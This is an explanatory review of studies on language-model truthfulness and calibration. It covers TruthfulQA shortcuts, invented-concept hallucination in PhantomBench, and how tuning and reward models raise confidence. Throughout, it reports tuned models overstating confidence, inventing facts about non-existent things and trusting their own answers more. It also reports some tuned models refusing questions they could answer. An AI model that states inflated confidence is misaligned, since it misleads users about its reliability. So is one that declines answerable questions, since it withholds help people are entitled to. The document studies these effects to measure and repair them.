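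The new version has shortcuts too. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model on the pairs of answers without the questions, and it picked the true one 83% of the time. Some of that accuracy may come from real knowledge, because a sentence about the memory of goldfish can be recognisably false without its question. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, ruled this out by giving a simple classifier only six features of each answer's style, such as length, hedging and number of negations. It sorted true answers from false with 68.9% accuracy. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones. That is natural in a test of misconceptions, where the right reply is often "No", but it lets a model gain points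 just by contradicting the question.

A shortcut in the data does not prove that models use it. Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that contributed most to the pattern, leaving 476 of 790, and the ranking of 14 open models stayed largely the same. The shortcut therefore makes absolute scores hard to interpret but seems to have distorted comparisons between models less.

### What tuning changed

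Within months, the first tuned models beat the original GPT-3. These were InstructGPT, WebGPT and an Anthropic model trained to act as if its prompt always asked for honesty. The largest tuned models also no longer did worse than the smaller ones. But scores rose slowly with size, and Lin and colleagues calculated that, if the trend continued in a straight line, an InstructGPT model with 10²⁰ parameters would score only 48% on the multiple-choice task. They correctly expected faster progress in practice. By January 2025, according to the benchmark's creators, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human level on the two-option version.

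They also compared base and tuned models that did about equally well on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, but the base models scored substantially lower on TruthfulQA. Because the comparison holds general ability roughly constant, it is the best evidence here that tuning itself reduces imitative falsehoods.

Base models no longer show the old trend either, and their scores now seem to improve with size. Nobody has established why. Larger models may have become better at recognising when a text calls for a correct answer. They may also have been trained on the test questions. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites evidence that TruthfulQA has leaked into training data, and the questions had been on the public web for years by then. The benchmark's creators were unsure whether the improvement extends to base models that write their own answers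 without examples.

TruthfulQA is now of little use for telling leading models apart. Lin and colleagues estimated that readers would dispute between 2 and 6% of their verdicts, so a gap of a few points near the top may reflect disputed verdicts rather than a difference in truthfulness. Developers may also have used the questions, or similar ones, to guide tuning. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) rates the benchmark as only moderately saturated, because the top models on a leaderboard were still 6.7 points apart. But that gap depends on which models the leaderboard includes. On one that Namjoo and colleagues consulted in May 2026, the highest score was 66.9%, from a model with only 8 billion parameters, and the spread among such models is weak evidence of how much the strongest models differ.

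### The same questions with lettered options

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested base models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters on a version of TruthfulQA with lettered answer options. Accuracy did not fall as model size increased, and the large models were well calibrated.

The result is consistent with the 2021 findings because the two tests measure different predictions. Lin and colleagues measured how probable each answer was as a sentence following the question. The imitation objective rewards a superstition on that measure if thousands of people have written it down. Lettered options make the text look like an exam, and in exams with answers, the next letter is usually correct. The same objective therefore rewards the true answer in that format.

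A difference between the companies' models can't easily explain the result, because Anthropic's earlier base models also got worse with size on the original form of the test. Those models had trained on less text than the ones Kadavath and colleagues used, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that the test's format explains the result.

Lin and colleagues' prompts give some further support. Their "helpful" prompt introduced a professor who avoids common myths and declines to comment unless completely certain. It nearly tripled GPT-3's truthfulness, mostly by making the model decline to answer. The refusals were selective, since the share of informative answers that were true rose from about 19% with the default prompt to about 34% with the helpful one. The model had some information about which of its answers were myths, but it did not use that information when asked ordinary questions.

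So a base model that repeats a misconception may still have learned the truth. In many cases, nothing in the question indicates that the answer should be true. This would explain how a modest amount of tuning could improve truthfulness so quickly, since tuning would only have to teach the model to answer with facts about mirrors that it had already learned.

The size of this effect is uncertain because Kadavath and colleagues used the version with paraphrased options and showed them all at once, which lets a model find the odd one out. Models also did worse on another test when "none of the above" replaced an option, which suggests that they were partly comparing the options rather than judging each alone. Scoring one base model in both formats, on the 476 cleaned pairs, would give a better estimate of how much of the model's knowledge the sentence format misses.

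### Rare and non-existent things

Changing the format can't extract a fact that the model never learned. The singleton-rate theorem predicts that a base model will guess at details that its training text states only once. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, call it well established that models make up more about a subject the more rarely it appears in their training data. Measuring this is hard because it requires reliable answers to thousands of obscure questions. Jung and Gonen avoided the problem by asking about things that don't exist, so any description must be made up.

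They built 62,411 such concepts by recombining pieces of real ones. "Nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", and other recombinations produced "hemophilia lymphoma" and the "Delta Air train crash". They kept only names with no exact match in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Then they asked 23 models whether each thing existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated or took place. Another language model judged whether each reply abstained. The table gives the percentage of replies that did not, for about a thousand invented technical terms:

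| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 3 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 4 | 14 | 7 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | 26 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11 | 51 | 6 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6 | 42 | 14 | 27 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33 | 87 | 69 | 85 |

Every model in the table was more likely to define an invented term than to accept, when asked directly, that it existed. The gap ranged from 5 percentage points for Qwen 3 14B to 54 for Gemma 3 12B. Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted 6% of the terms when asked directly, but explained 42% when asked what they meant. So the models often had information that cast doubt on a term, but didn't use it when the question assumed the term was real. As with the lettered options, the wording of the question determined whether the models used the information in their answers.

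Larger models did not always do better. Within the Qwen 3 family, models improved up to 14 billion parameters and then got worse at 32 billion. The two Llama models are weaker evidence because they differ in version as well as size. Training on a specialist field had mixed results. A medical version of Gemma 3 answered 47% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general version, but a legal version of Mistral did worse than its general counterpart, answering 90% compared with 64%.

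To connect these results with rare facts, Jung and Gonen added real concepts, both common (at least 500 matches in the document collection) and rare (no more than 15). Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, the abstention rate on invented concepts correlated strongly with the rate on rare real ones (0.78) and weakly with the rate on common ones (0.31). Models evidently treat rare concepts much like invented ones. But the researchers recorded only whether a model abstained on the rare concepts, not whether its answers were right, so the experiment does not show how quickly errors increase as concepts become rarer.

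Based on a web search, 4.6% of the invented names checked may belong to real things, though leaving them out did not change the findings. A more practical objection is that many products now search the web before answering. Jung and Gonen noticed that this often helps models abstain, because the search finds nothing. They expect it to help less with rare terms that return a few poor matches, and in places such as hospitals, where privacy may rule out a search.

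### When a name seems familiar

Two studies of language models' internal activity suggest what determines whether a model answers a question. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler patterns, to find patterns that separated known names from unknown ones. One pattern was active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The same two patterns separated known from unknown names in all four categories.

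The researchers found these patterns in the base model, then altered them in the tuned one. Strengthening the "unknown" pattern made the smaller Gemma 2 model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could make it refuse a question about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" pattern could make it invent facts about a player who did not exist. The effects were weaker in two larger models, and the alterations were large compared with normal activity. Still, the base model already had a signal for whether it could recall anything about a name, and tuning seems to have connected that signal to refusal.

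In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced more of the mechanism in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Outside the format of a conversation, the model completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". Imitation should produce a sport here, because such sentences nearly always end in one. When a user asked the same thing in a conversation, the model's reply was an apology and a statement that it could find no record of him.

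The researchers found that the conversation format alone activates a group of "can't answer" features, so the model refuses by default. Features that respond to familiar people and subjects suppress the refusal. Michael Jordan's name activates these familiarity features, and the model answers "basketball". When the researchers activated them artificially for Batkin, the model named a sport seemingly at random, sometimes chess.

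This arrangement fails when the model recognizes a name but cannot recall the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. His name had partly activated the "known" features. Suppressing these features strongly enough made the model decline to answer. It declined without any suppression when asked about a less famous researcher.

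The account rests on a few hand-picked examples and one small model, and some interventions did not work as expected. For instance, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

### Failures of imitation and failures of tuning

These experiments trace the content of most false answers to imitation. The answers involving bad luck, pickleball and the famous paper are all plausible continuations that a base model would produce without any tuning. Tuning adds a decision about whether to give the answer, which can cause errors that a base model can't make. A tuned model can refuse a question it could answer correctly. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which abstained most often on invented concepts, also tended to abstain more on common real ones. A tuned model can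 also give a guess because a name is familiar, and the guess then sounds like it comes from an assistant that ordinarily says when it doesn't know.

A model can admit that it doesn't know an answer and still invent facts in the same reply. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstentions and found false or made-up claims about related matters in 11 of them. Counting every abstention as a success would overlook these claims.

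How much the imitation objective contributes to these errors is harder to measure. Across all of PhantomBench, six tuned models of 7 to 12 billion parameters failed to abstain at rates from 7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73% for Gemma 3 12B. All six first learned to predict text, so the imitation objective alone cannot explain such a wide range. Differences in tuning are the most likely cause, but the models also had different training text, and Jung and Gonen did not test any base models. Testing the base version of each model on the same questions would show how much of the range existed before tuning.

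## Experiments comparing the calibration of base and tuned models

Jung and Gonen tested only tuned models on their invented concepts, but researchers studying calibration have often tested the same model before and after tuning. In theory, a base model that answers directly should be calibrated, and reinforcement learning or preference training can undo this. Most experiments support this theory, but their results differ on how much tuning worsens calibration and whether a tuned model can compensate by stating its confidence in words.

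### The first measurements

In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues found that their larger base models were well calibrated on most tests with lettered options, even on logic questions that the models often got wrong. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included five solved examples.

The researchers then made the task harder by replacing the last option with "none of the above" in MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. Accuracy fell sharply. The largest model chose the new option too rarely and assigned it poorly calibrated probabilities, and even 20 solved examples did not help. Using the new option properly requires judging whether any answer is right, which is closer to what a user needs from an answer engine. The same model did much better when asked whether a single proposed answer was true or false. It was then well calibrated except at very high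 and very low probabilities, so the unfamiliar option may have caused part of the problem.

Kadavath and colleagues also looked briefly at models trained with RLHF, which seemed very poorly calibrated. The researchers largely corrected this by changing the temperature, a setting that makes a model's probabilities more or less extreme. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives one option 97% and three others 1% each, a temperature of 2.5 lowers the favourite to about 68% and raises the others to about 11% each. The order of the options stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

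The same temperature, 2.5, worked on three different tests, which suggests that tuning had exaggerated the models' preferences fairly evenly without erasing their information about which answers were doubtful. Kadavath and colleagues called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that no single temperature could correct.

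OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the comparison widely known. On part of MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, the expected calibration error (ECE), or average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.007 in the base model to 0.074 after tuning. Tuning also made the model better at avoiding popular errors. On TruthfulQA, the base GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but the tuned version did much better.

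The tuned GPT-4 was still far better calibrated than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of both models on official practice questions for the American medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen option a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar confidence. The questions were behind a paywall, and the researchers looked for signs that GPT-4 had memorised them but found none. The researchers, who worked at Microsoft and OpenAI, also tested the base version of GPT-4 and found it 3 to 5% more accurate than the released one. They reported calibration only for the released version, so their results don't show how tuning affected it.

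### Separating tuning from the chat format

A tuned model normally receives text in a chat template, which marks each turn as the user's or the assistant's. These models often begin with "Certainly" or "Sure", so the probability of the first token may have little to do with the answer. Tuned models may therefore look miscalibrated only because researchers test them in this format.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested this on six pairs of models with public weights. They gave MMLU questions to each base model, to the tuned version in the same plain format, and to the tuned version in the chat format. The table shows the ECE, calculated from the probabilities of the option letters:

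| Model | Base | Tuned, plain format | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

Tuning added about 13 percentage points to the average ECE and the chat format added nearly 3 more, so most of the increase came from tuning itself. Tuning also raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average, and the chat format raised it by another 1.1.

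The gain in accuracy did not make up for the loss of calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also calculated the Brier score, the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). This score, which depends on both calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, got worse in all six pairs.

The effect of tuning varied widely between models. From the base version to the tuned version in the chat format, ECE rose by 5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and by 36 points for Gemma 3 4B. The companies tuned their models in different ways, some of which do far less damage than others, so the average over six pairs is a poor guide to how tuning will affect another model.

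### The same models on harder questions

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, found much larger changes on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. They were studying model merging, a repair that blends the weights of a base model with those of its tuned version, so they first measured both:

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | Right, base | Right, tuned |
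|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.07 | 0.66 | 11.2% | 14.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.02 | 0.64 | 27.9% | 29.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.02 | 0.53 | 42.4% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.04 | 0.48 | 49.4% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.06 | 0.33 | 28.7% | 28.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.04 | 0.47 | 32.1% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.45 | 43.6% | 43.1% |

Tuning hardly changed accuracy, which fell in four of the seven pairs, but it did change confidence. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%.

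The tuned Gemma 3 27B had an ECE of 0.48 on MMLU-Pro, where it got 52% of the questions wrong. A model that is completely certain of every answer has an ECE equal to its error rate, so 0.48 is close to the worst that overconfidence could have produced. The model must have been about 96% confident on average. On the easier MMLU questions that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used, it got about 26% wrong and had an ECE of 0.25, so it was nearly certain there too. Its ECE was about twice as high on MMLU-Pro mainly because it made about twice as many mistakes.

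A model's accuracy limits how overconfident it can appear, which complicates comparisons across years and companies. A model that gets 90% of a test right can be overconfident by at most 10 points on average on that test, however it was tuned. GPT-4's small ECE may therefore partly reflect its high accuracy, and a modern model could have a small ECE on an old exam even if it is almost certain of every wrong answer.

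### Open questions

Because users rarely give an answer engine four options to choose from, Nakkiran and colleagues tested free-form answers. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama and other families. The questions came from two factual sets, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and two sets of mathematics problems. Each prompt included five solved examples. Each model answered every question 50 times, and the researchers took the share of answers with the most common meaning as its confidence.

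Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated. This held for models with fewer than a billion parameters, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration improved with size, but they used multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Small models may have trouble with that format because it requires them to connect an answer with its letter.

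Many of the tuned models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. To find out which part of tuning was responsible, the researchers compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version that had gone through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and that same version after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The third version was badly calibrated, and the other two were better. As the theory predicts, calibration got worse only after training that doesn't minimise log loss. This is the closest to a controlled experiment on the question, because each version was trained from the one before, but it covers one small model and one set of preferences.

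On mathematics problems, base models were calibrated when they had to answer immediately, but underconfident when they wrote out their working first. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but often only a modest majority of attempts, or fewer, reached it. If 30 of 50 attempts end in 42 and the rest are scattered over other numbers, the model's confidence in 42 is 60%, although 42 is almost certainly right. Tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on the other set, which consists mostly of competition problems.

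Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to the model's inability to predict the result of its own reasoning. They tested this on Qwen2.5 base models by training a small addition to each network to predict the distribution of the model's answers from the question alone. The better these predictions were, the better calibrated the model was. The correlation supports their explanation, though hard problems might cause both the poor predictions and the poor calibration.

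The researchers did not test models on TruthfulQA, but they would not be surprised to find base models miscalibrated on it, because its questions about misconceptions differ from most of the training text. Their method would also take a lot of computation in practice, since a service that measured confidence this way would have to answer every question many times. It would then need a way to show the user the result.

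### Asking a model how sure it is

A cheaper method is to ask. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tried this on five tuned models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 70B Chat. They compared the confidence the models stated with the confidence implied by their answers. The companies did not all reveal token probabilities, so the researchers asked each question ten times and counted how often the most common answer came up. GPT-4's ECE was:

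| Questions | From repeated answers | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

In the last column, the model gave four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers scored the one it rated most likely. People also become less overconfident when they have to consider alternatives. Across the five models and three sets of questions, stated confidence had the lower ECE in 12 of 15 cases with one guess and in 14 of 15 with four. Reasoning step by step before stating a confidence did not help.

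Some models stated their confidence in phrases such as "almost certain", which the researchers converted into numbers using a survey of 123 people on social media. Percentages worked at least as well as these phrases.

The comparison may slightly favor stated confidence. With ten answers, the implied confidence can only be a multiple of 10%, and a model that gives the same answer ten times counts as completely certain. Doubling the number of answers made no meaningful difference for GPT-3.5. But the researchers sampled the Claude models at their default setting, which discards less likely tokens and so probably made the answers more uniform than sampling from the models' full probabilities would have.

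Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues seem to contradict this hopeful result. They asked their base and tuned models about each of the four options to an MMLU question in turn. The models had to judge whether the option was true, give a percentage, or choose from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high". Averaged over the six pairs, the ECE was:

| Measure of confidence | Base | Tuned, chat format |
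|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Stated phrase | 0.34 | 0.50 |

Base models did better on every measure in every pair.

The two papers made different comparisons, so both can be right. Tian and colleagues compared two signals from the same tuned model, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the same signal in a base model and a tuned one. A tuned model's stated confidence may be better calibrated than its probabilities and still worse calibrated than a base model's. Tian and colleagues also found that RLHF generally made the probabilities of Llama 2 70B less well calibrated, so the papers do not disagree on that point.

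Much of the difference between an ECE of 0.61 and GPT-4's 0.024 on quiz questions comes from the scoring. Tian and colleagues scored only the model's chosen answer, whereas Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues scored all four options, three of which are always wrong. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every option and gets 70% of the questions right. Its ECE is 0.20 for its chosen answers but 0.65 for all four options, because only a quarter of the options are correct. Scoring every option is useful because it shows whether a model assigns low confidence to wrong answers, but users mostly see the answers a model chooses.

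The models differed as well. Tian and colleagues tested only one model with public weights, Llama 2 70B Chat, and stated confidence helped least consistently in that model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used only models with public weights for this comparison. The strongest models of 2023 may have been able to state their confidence accurately when smaller ones could not.

The base models' lead is also less useful than it looks, because users of an answer engine see its words, and base models are bad at putting their well-calibrated probabilities into words. Qwen3 4B had an ECE of 0.04 when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured its confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters, and 0.45 when they asked it for percentages. Neither paper had base and tuned versions of a model answer the same open questions and then state their confidence in their answers. That experiment would settle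 more of the disagreement than another multiple-choice test.

### Confidence in its own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a further effect of the chat format. They showed the tuned models a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They placed the answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's turn.

The models were more confident in answers that appeared as their own. The average difference was 16 percentage points when confidence was measured by the probability of "true", 18 when measured by stated percentages and 27 when measured by phrases. Calibration was also worse for these answers, with expected calibration error 10 to 26 points higher. The effect varied in size, and for Llama 3.1 70B the difference in stated percentages was only 1.5 points.

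Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should total 100%. The total averaged between 198% and 315%, depending on the measure, when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and between 135% and 243% when they came from the user. The models were overconfident in both cases, but considerably more so when the answers appeared to be their own.

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues asked base models to judge their own answers. These were harder for the models to classify than answers from people or smaller models. The researchers pointed out that a language model usually cannot distinguish its own tokens from someone else's. A chat template supplies that information by labelling the turns.

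Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model behaves as if it would not have given an answer without good reason. They contrast this with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, which should instead have raised confidence in the user's answers. The test does not fully isolate the effect of who gave the answer. In the version with stated percentages, the question also changed from asking about "your answer" to asking about "the answer", which may have contributed. With the lettered questions, the researchers put every option in the assistant's turn, including ones the model would never have chosen. But the effect also appeared on arithmetic problems, TruthfulQA and MMLU questions without options, so it does not depend on the lettered format.

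These models were most overconfident about answers in the assistant's turn, which is where the answer is when a user asks a chatbot "Are you sure?" A user who instead pastes the answer into a new conversation and asks whether it is correct should get a somewhat more sceptical reply.

### Telling right answers from wrong

An overconfident model's confidence scores can still be useful. If tuning raised every score from the 40–70% range to the 90–97% range without changing their order, the ECE would get worse but the AUROC would stay the same. Users could still pick out the doubtful answers by learning to distrust any with a score below 94%.

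In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that tuning can weaken this ability too. They asked the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B each question 12 times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, since a model whose answers vary is presumably unsure. On TriviaQA, this measure had an AUROC of 0.875 for the base model and 0.792 for the chat model. On Natural Questions, the set of Google queries, the figures were 0.778 and 0.681.

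The wording of the question explained part of the gap. When the researchers spread the 12 answers over six paraphrases of each question, the chat model improved to 0.836 and 0.731, while the base model hardly changed. The chat model's answers were evidently consistent within one phrasing but differed between phrasings, so repeating the same question made it look more confident than it was. Rephrasing a question is therefore a better check than regenerating the answer. The experiment covers one small model from 2023. A single temperature change could not repair this kind of loss, although it did repair the calibration of Kadavath and colleagues' models.

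One exception is *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), which reports that tuned Qwen3 models had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than their base versions, at every size and with all three methods of measuring confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found instead that tuning raised the ECE of two Qwen3 models, one of them from 0.04 to 0.24. These findings cannot both be true of Qwen3 in general, so the result must depend on how researchers ask the questions and measure confidence. A base model may do badly simply because it does not follow the instructions of a test designed for chatbots.

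Most of the evidence still suggests that base models are better calibrated than their tuned versions. *SupportCal* (2026), which uses base models as a reference for correcting tuned ones, says this is "often" the case, which is about as strong a claim as the experiments justify. The pattern has held across several companies' models and several research groups for probabilities read directly from the model. The evidence is thinner and more mixed for the confidence that models state and for their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

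### What the tests leave out

Most of these experiments used models with public weights and at most 72 billion parameters, because researchers need access to the base version and its probabilities. Most also asked the model for a letter or a short answer. But a user who asks about a drug's side effects may receive ten statements, some right and some wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that there is no agreed way to define the confidence or correctness of such an answer.

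Prompts with solved examples also help base models, because the examples make clear that the text is a quiz with correct answers. A base model that is well calibrated after five examples may therefore not be well calibrated in ordinary use, when someone types in a question without them.

Readers also can't directly compare figures from different papers, because the papers calculated ECE differently. Kadavath and colleagues used groups with equal numbers of answers, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used equal ranges of confidence, and Nakkiran and colleagues used a smoothed version without fixed groups. Comparisons within a paper are safer, but they usually compare a base model with a finished product that has been through several stages of tuning. Apart from the three Mistral versions, they therefore give little indication of which stage worsened calibration.

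### The leading closed models

Companies could make the same comparison for their strongest models, but recent reports do not include it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found no calibration results in any of them, though each report covered dozens of tests of ability and safety. They present the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

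Outside researchers have measured some closed models but not their base versions. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports an ECE of 21.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o before recalibration with a smaller, open base model as a reference. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the own-answer effect in GPT-5.2. When an MMLU answer appeared as the model's own, its confidence, measured by phrases, was 22 points higher and its ECE was 11 points worse. Kalai and colleagues tested four closed models in 2026, and all four answered too often when errors carried a high penalty.

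These results suggest that poor calibration also occurs beyond small open models. They cannot show that tuning caused it, because only the companies can test the base versions on the same questions. OpenAI published a comparison of the base and tuned versions of GPT-4 as a pair of charts, and a company that already runs MMLU on both versions of a model could do the same with little extra work.

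## Experiments on why tuning makes models overconfident, and on repairs

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it gave three reasons why the model's plausible false answers were hard to fix: reinforcement learning had no source of truth, training the model to be cautious made it give fewer correct answers, and example answers reflected what their writers knew instead of what the model knew. OpenAI gave no measurements to support these claims, but researchers have since tested versions of all three.

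### Example answers from people who know more than the model

Suppose someone writing example answers knows that a place called Benedict is in Hubbard County, but the base model never learned this. Tuning on the example then trains the model to name a county without any basis. Several researchers had suspected that such examples teach a model to make things up in general.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model. They asked it each question with ten different sets of solved examples, and each time recorded its most probable answer and 16 random samples. Benedict counted as unknown because the model's answers included Louisiana and New Mexico but never Hubbard County. They then tuned copies of the model on equally large sets of questions and tested each copy on new ones.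 The table gives the percentage of right answers:

| Facts used for tuning | All questions, short tuning | All questions, long tuning | Well-known facts, short tuning | Well-known facts, long tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right before tuning | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Sometimes right before tuning | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Never right before tuning | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

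Short tuning stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, usually after five to ten passes through the examples, while long tuning took 50 passes. The model learned new facts slowly, so short tuning ended before it had learned many of them, and removing the new facts from mixed sets made almost no difference. After long tuning, the copy trained only on new facts got just over half the well-known facts right. Accuracy also fell on types of question absent from the tuning data. Gekhman and colleagues therefore thought the model had learned to answer without grounds.

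Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the loss in small open models but favoured another explanation. They invented places and taught a model which country each was in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Training on either kind teaches the model to answer questions about unfamiliar places, so both should encourage groundless answers equally. But training on a million realistic names lowered the model's accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, while training on codes lowered it by at most 4. With 10,000 places, the loss grew from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the names became more like real ones.

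On this account, new facts interfere with similar old ones. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also makes "Greece" a more likely answer for Milan. The earlier explanation could also fit the results if the model had learned to guess only about codes, or if a habit of guessing spreads more easily between similar names, but measurements inside the network favour interference. The model's representations of real places shifted by about 11% after training on realistic names and by about 5% after training on codes.

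Both experiments mainly count facts that the model lost, whereas OpenAI was also concerned with questions that the model could never answer. Gekhman and colleagues came closer to that problem by taking a tuning set in which half the facts were new and replacing the answers to those with "I don't know". After short tuning, their results work out as follows for every 100 test questions:

| Example answers for new facts | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
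|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answers | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |

After training on examples of abstention, the model learned to abstain, and long tuning no longer made its answers less accurate. But it also gave about seven fewer right answers per hundred questions, the loss from caution that OpenAI had described. The trade is worthwhile if the harm of a wrong answer is more than about a fifth of the benefit of a right one. The experiment covers one model and short answers, so the balance could differ for other models or longer answers.

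Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, tuned Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions and found that its calibration got worse when more of the facts were already familiar to it. With familiar facts, accuracy stopped rising after about 200 training steps, but confidence kept rising. With new facts, accuracy and confidence rose together, so new facts do not necessarily make a model overconfident. Training can keep increasing a model's certainty after it has nothing left to learn about a fact, because the loss on an example keeps falling as the probability of its answer approaches 100%.

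The two findings are compatible because they concern different harms. Training on new facts made a model less accurate about what it already knew, while training on familiar facts made it more confident without making it more accurate. Choosing example answers that match what the model already knows, as OpenAI's explanation might suggest, could therefore prevent some false answers but make the remaining ones more confident.

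### What reward models prefer

The lack of a source of truth matters more if a reward model gives confident answers higher scores whether or not they are correct. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested this with RewardBench, a benchmark of paired answers, one better than the other. They added a line to each answer stating a confidence from 0 to 10. When two answers differed only in this number, the reward models consistently preferred the one with high confidence, even when both were copies of the worse answer from the original pair. When the better answer had low confidence and the worse one had high confidence, the reward models chose the worse one much more often than they had without the confidence lines.

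The researchers also compared models' stated confidence on a set of common-sense questions before and after preference training. It varied widely before and was mostly near the top of the scale afterwards, as one would expect if the reward favoured high confidence scores.

They then changed the reward, in one version by training the reward model to prefer high confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones. On the GSM8K school word problems, a Llama 3 8B model tuned with this reward had an ECE 6.4 points lower than one tuned in the usual way, and its accuracy was 2.7 points higher. Because changing the reward changed the outcome, the evidence for this cause is stronger than a before-and-after comparison alone.

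A second version leaves the reward model unchanged and corrects its score:

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − m)(s − 0.5)

Here r̂ is the score of the answer without its confidence statement, m is a running average of such scores, and s is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. If the model states 90% confidence, an answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8 points, and one that scores one point below average loses 0.8.

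Neither version requires anyone to know the right answers, which saves the work of collecting them. But the model learns to be confident when the reward model scores an answer highly, whether or not the answer is true. If raters share a misconception, stating it with 90% confidence can earn a bonus.

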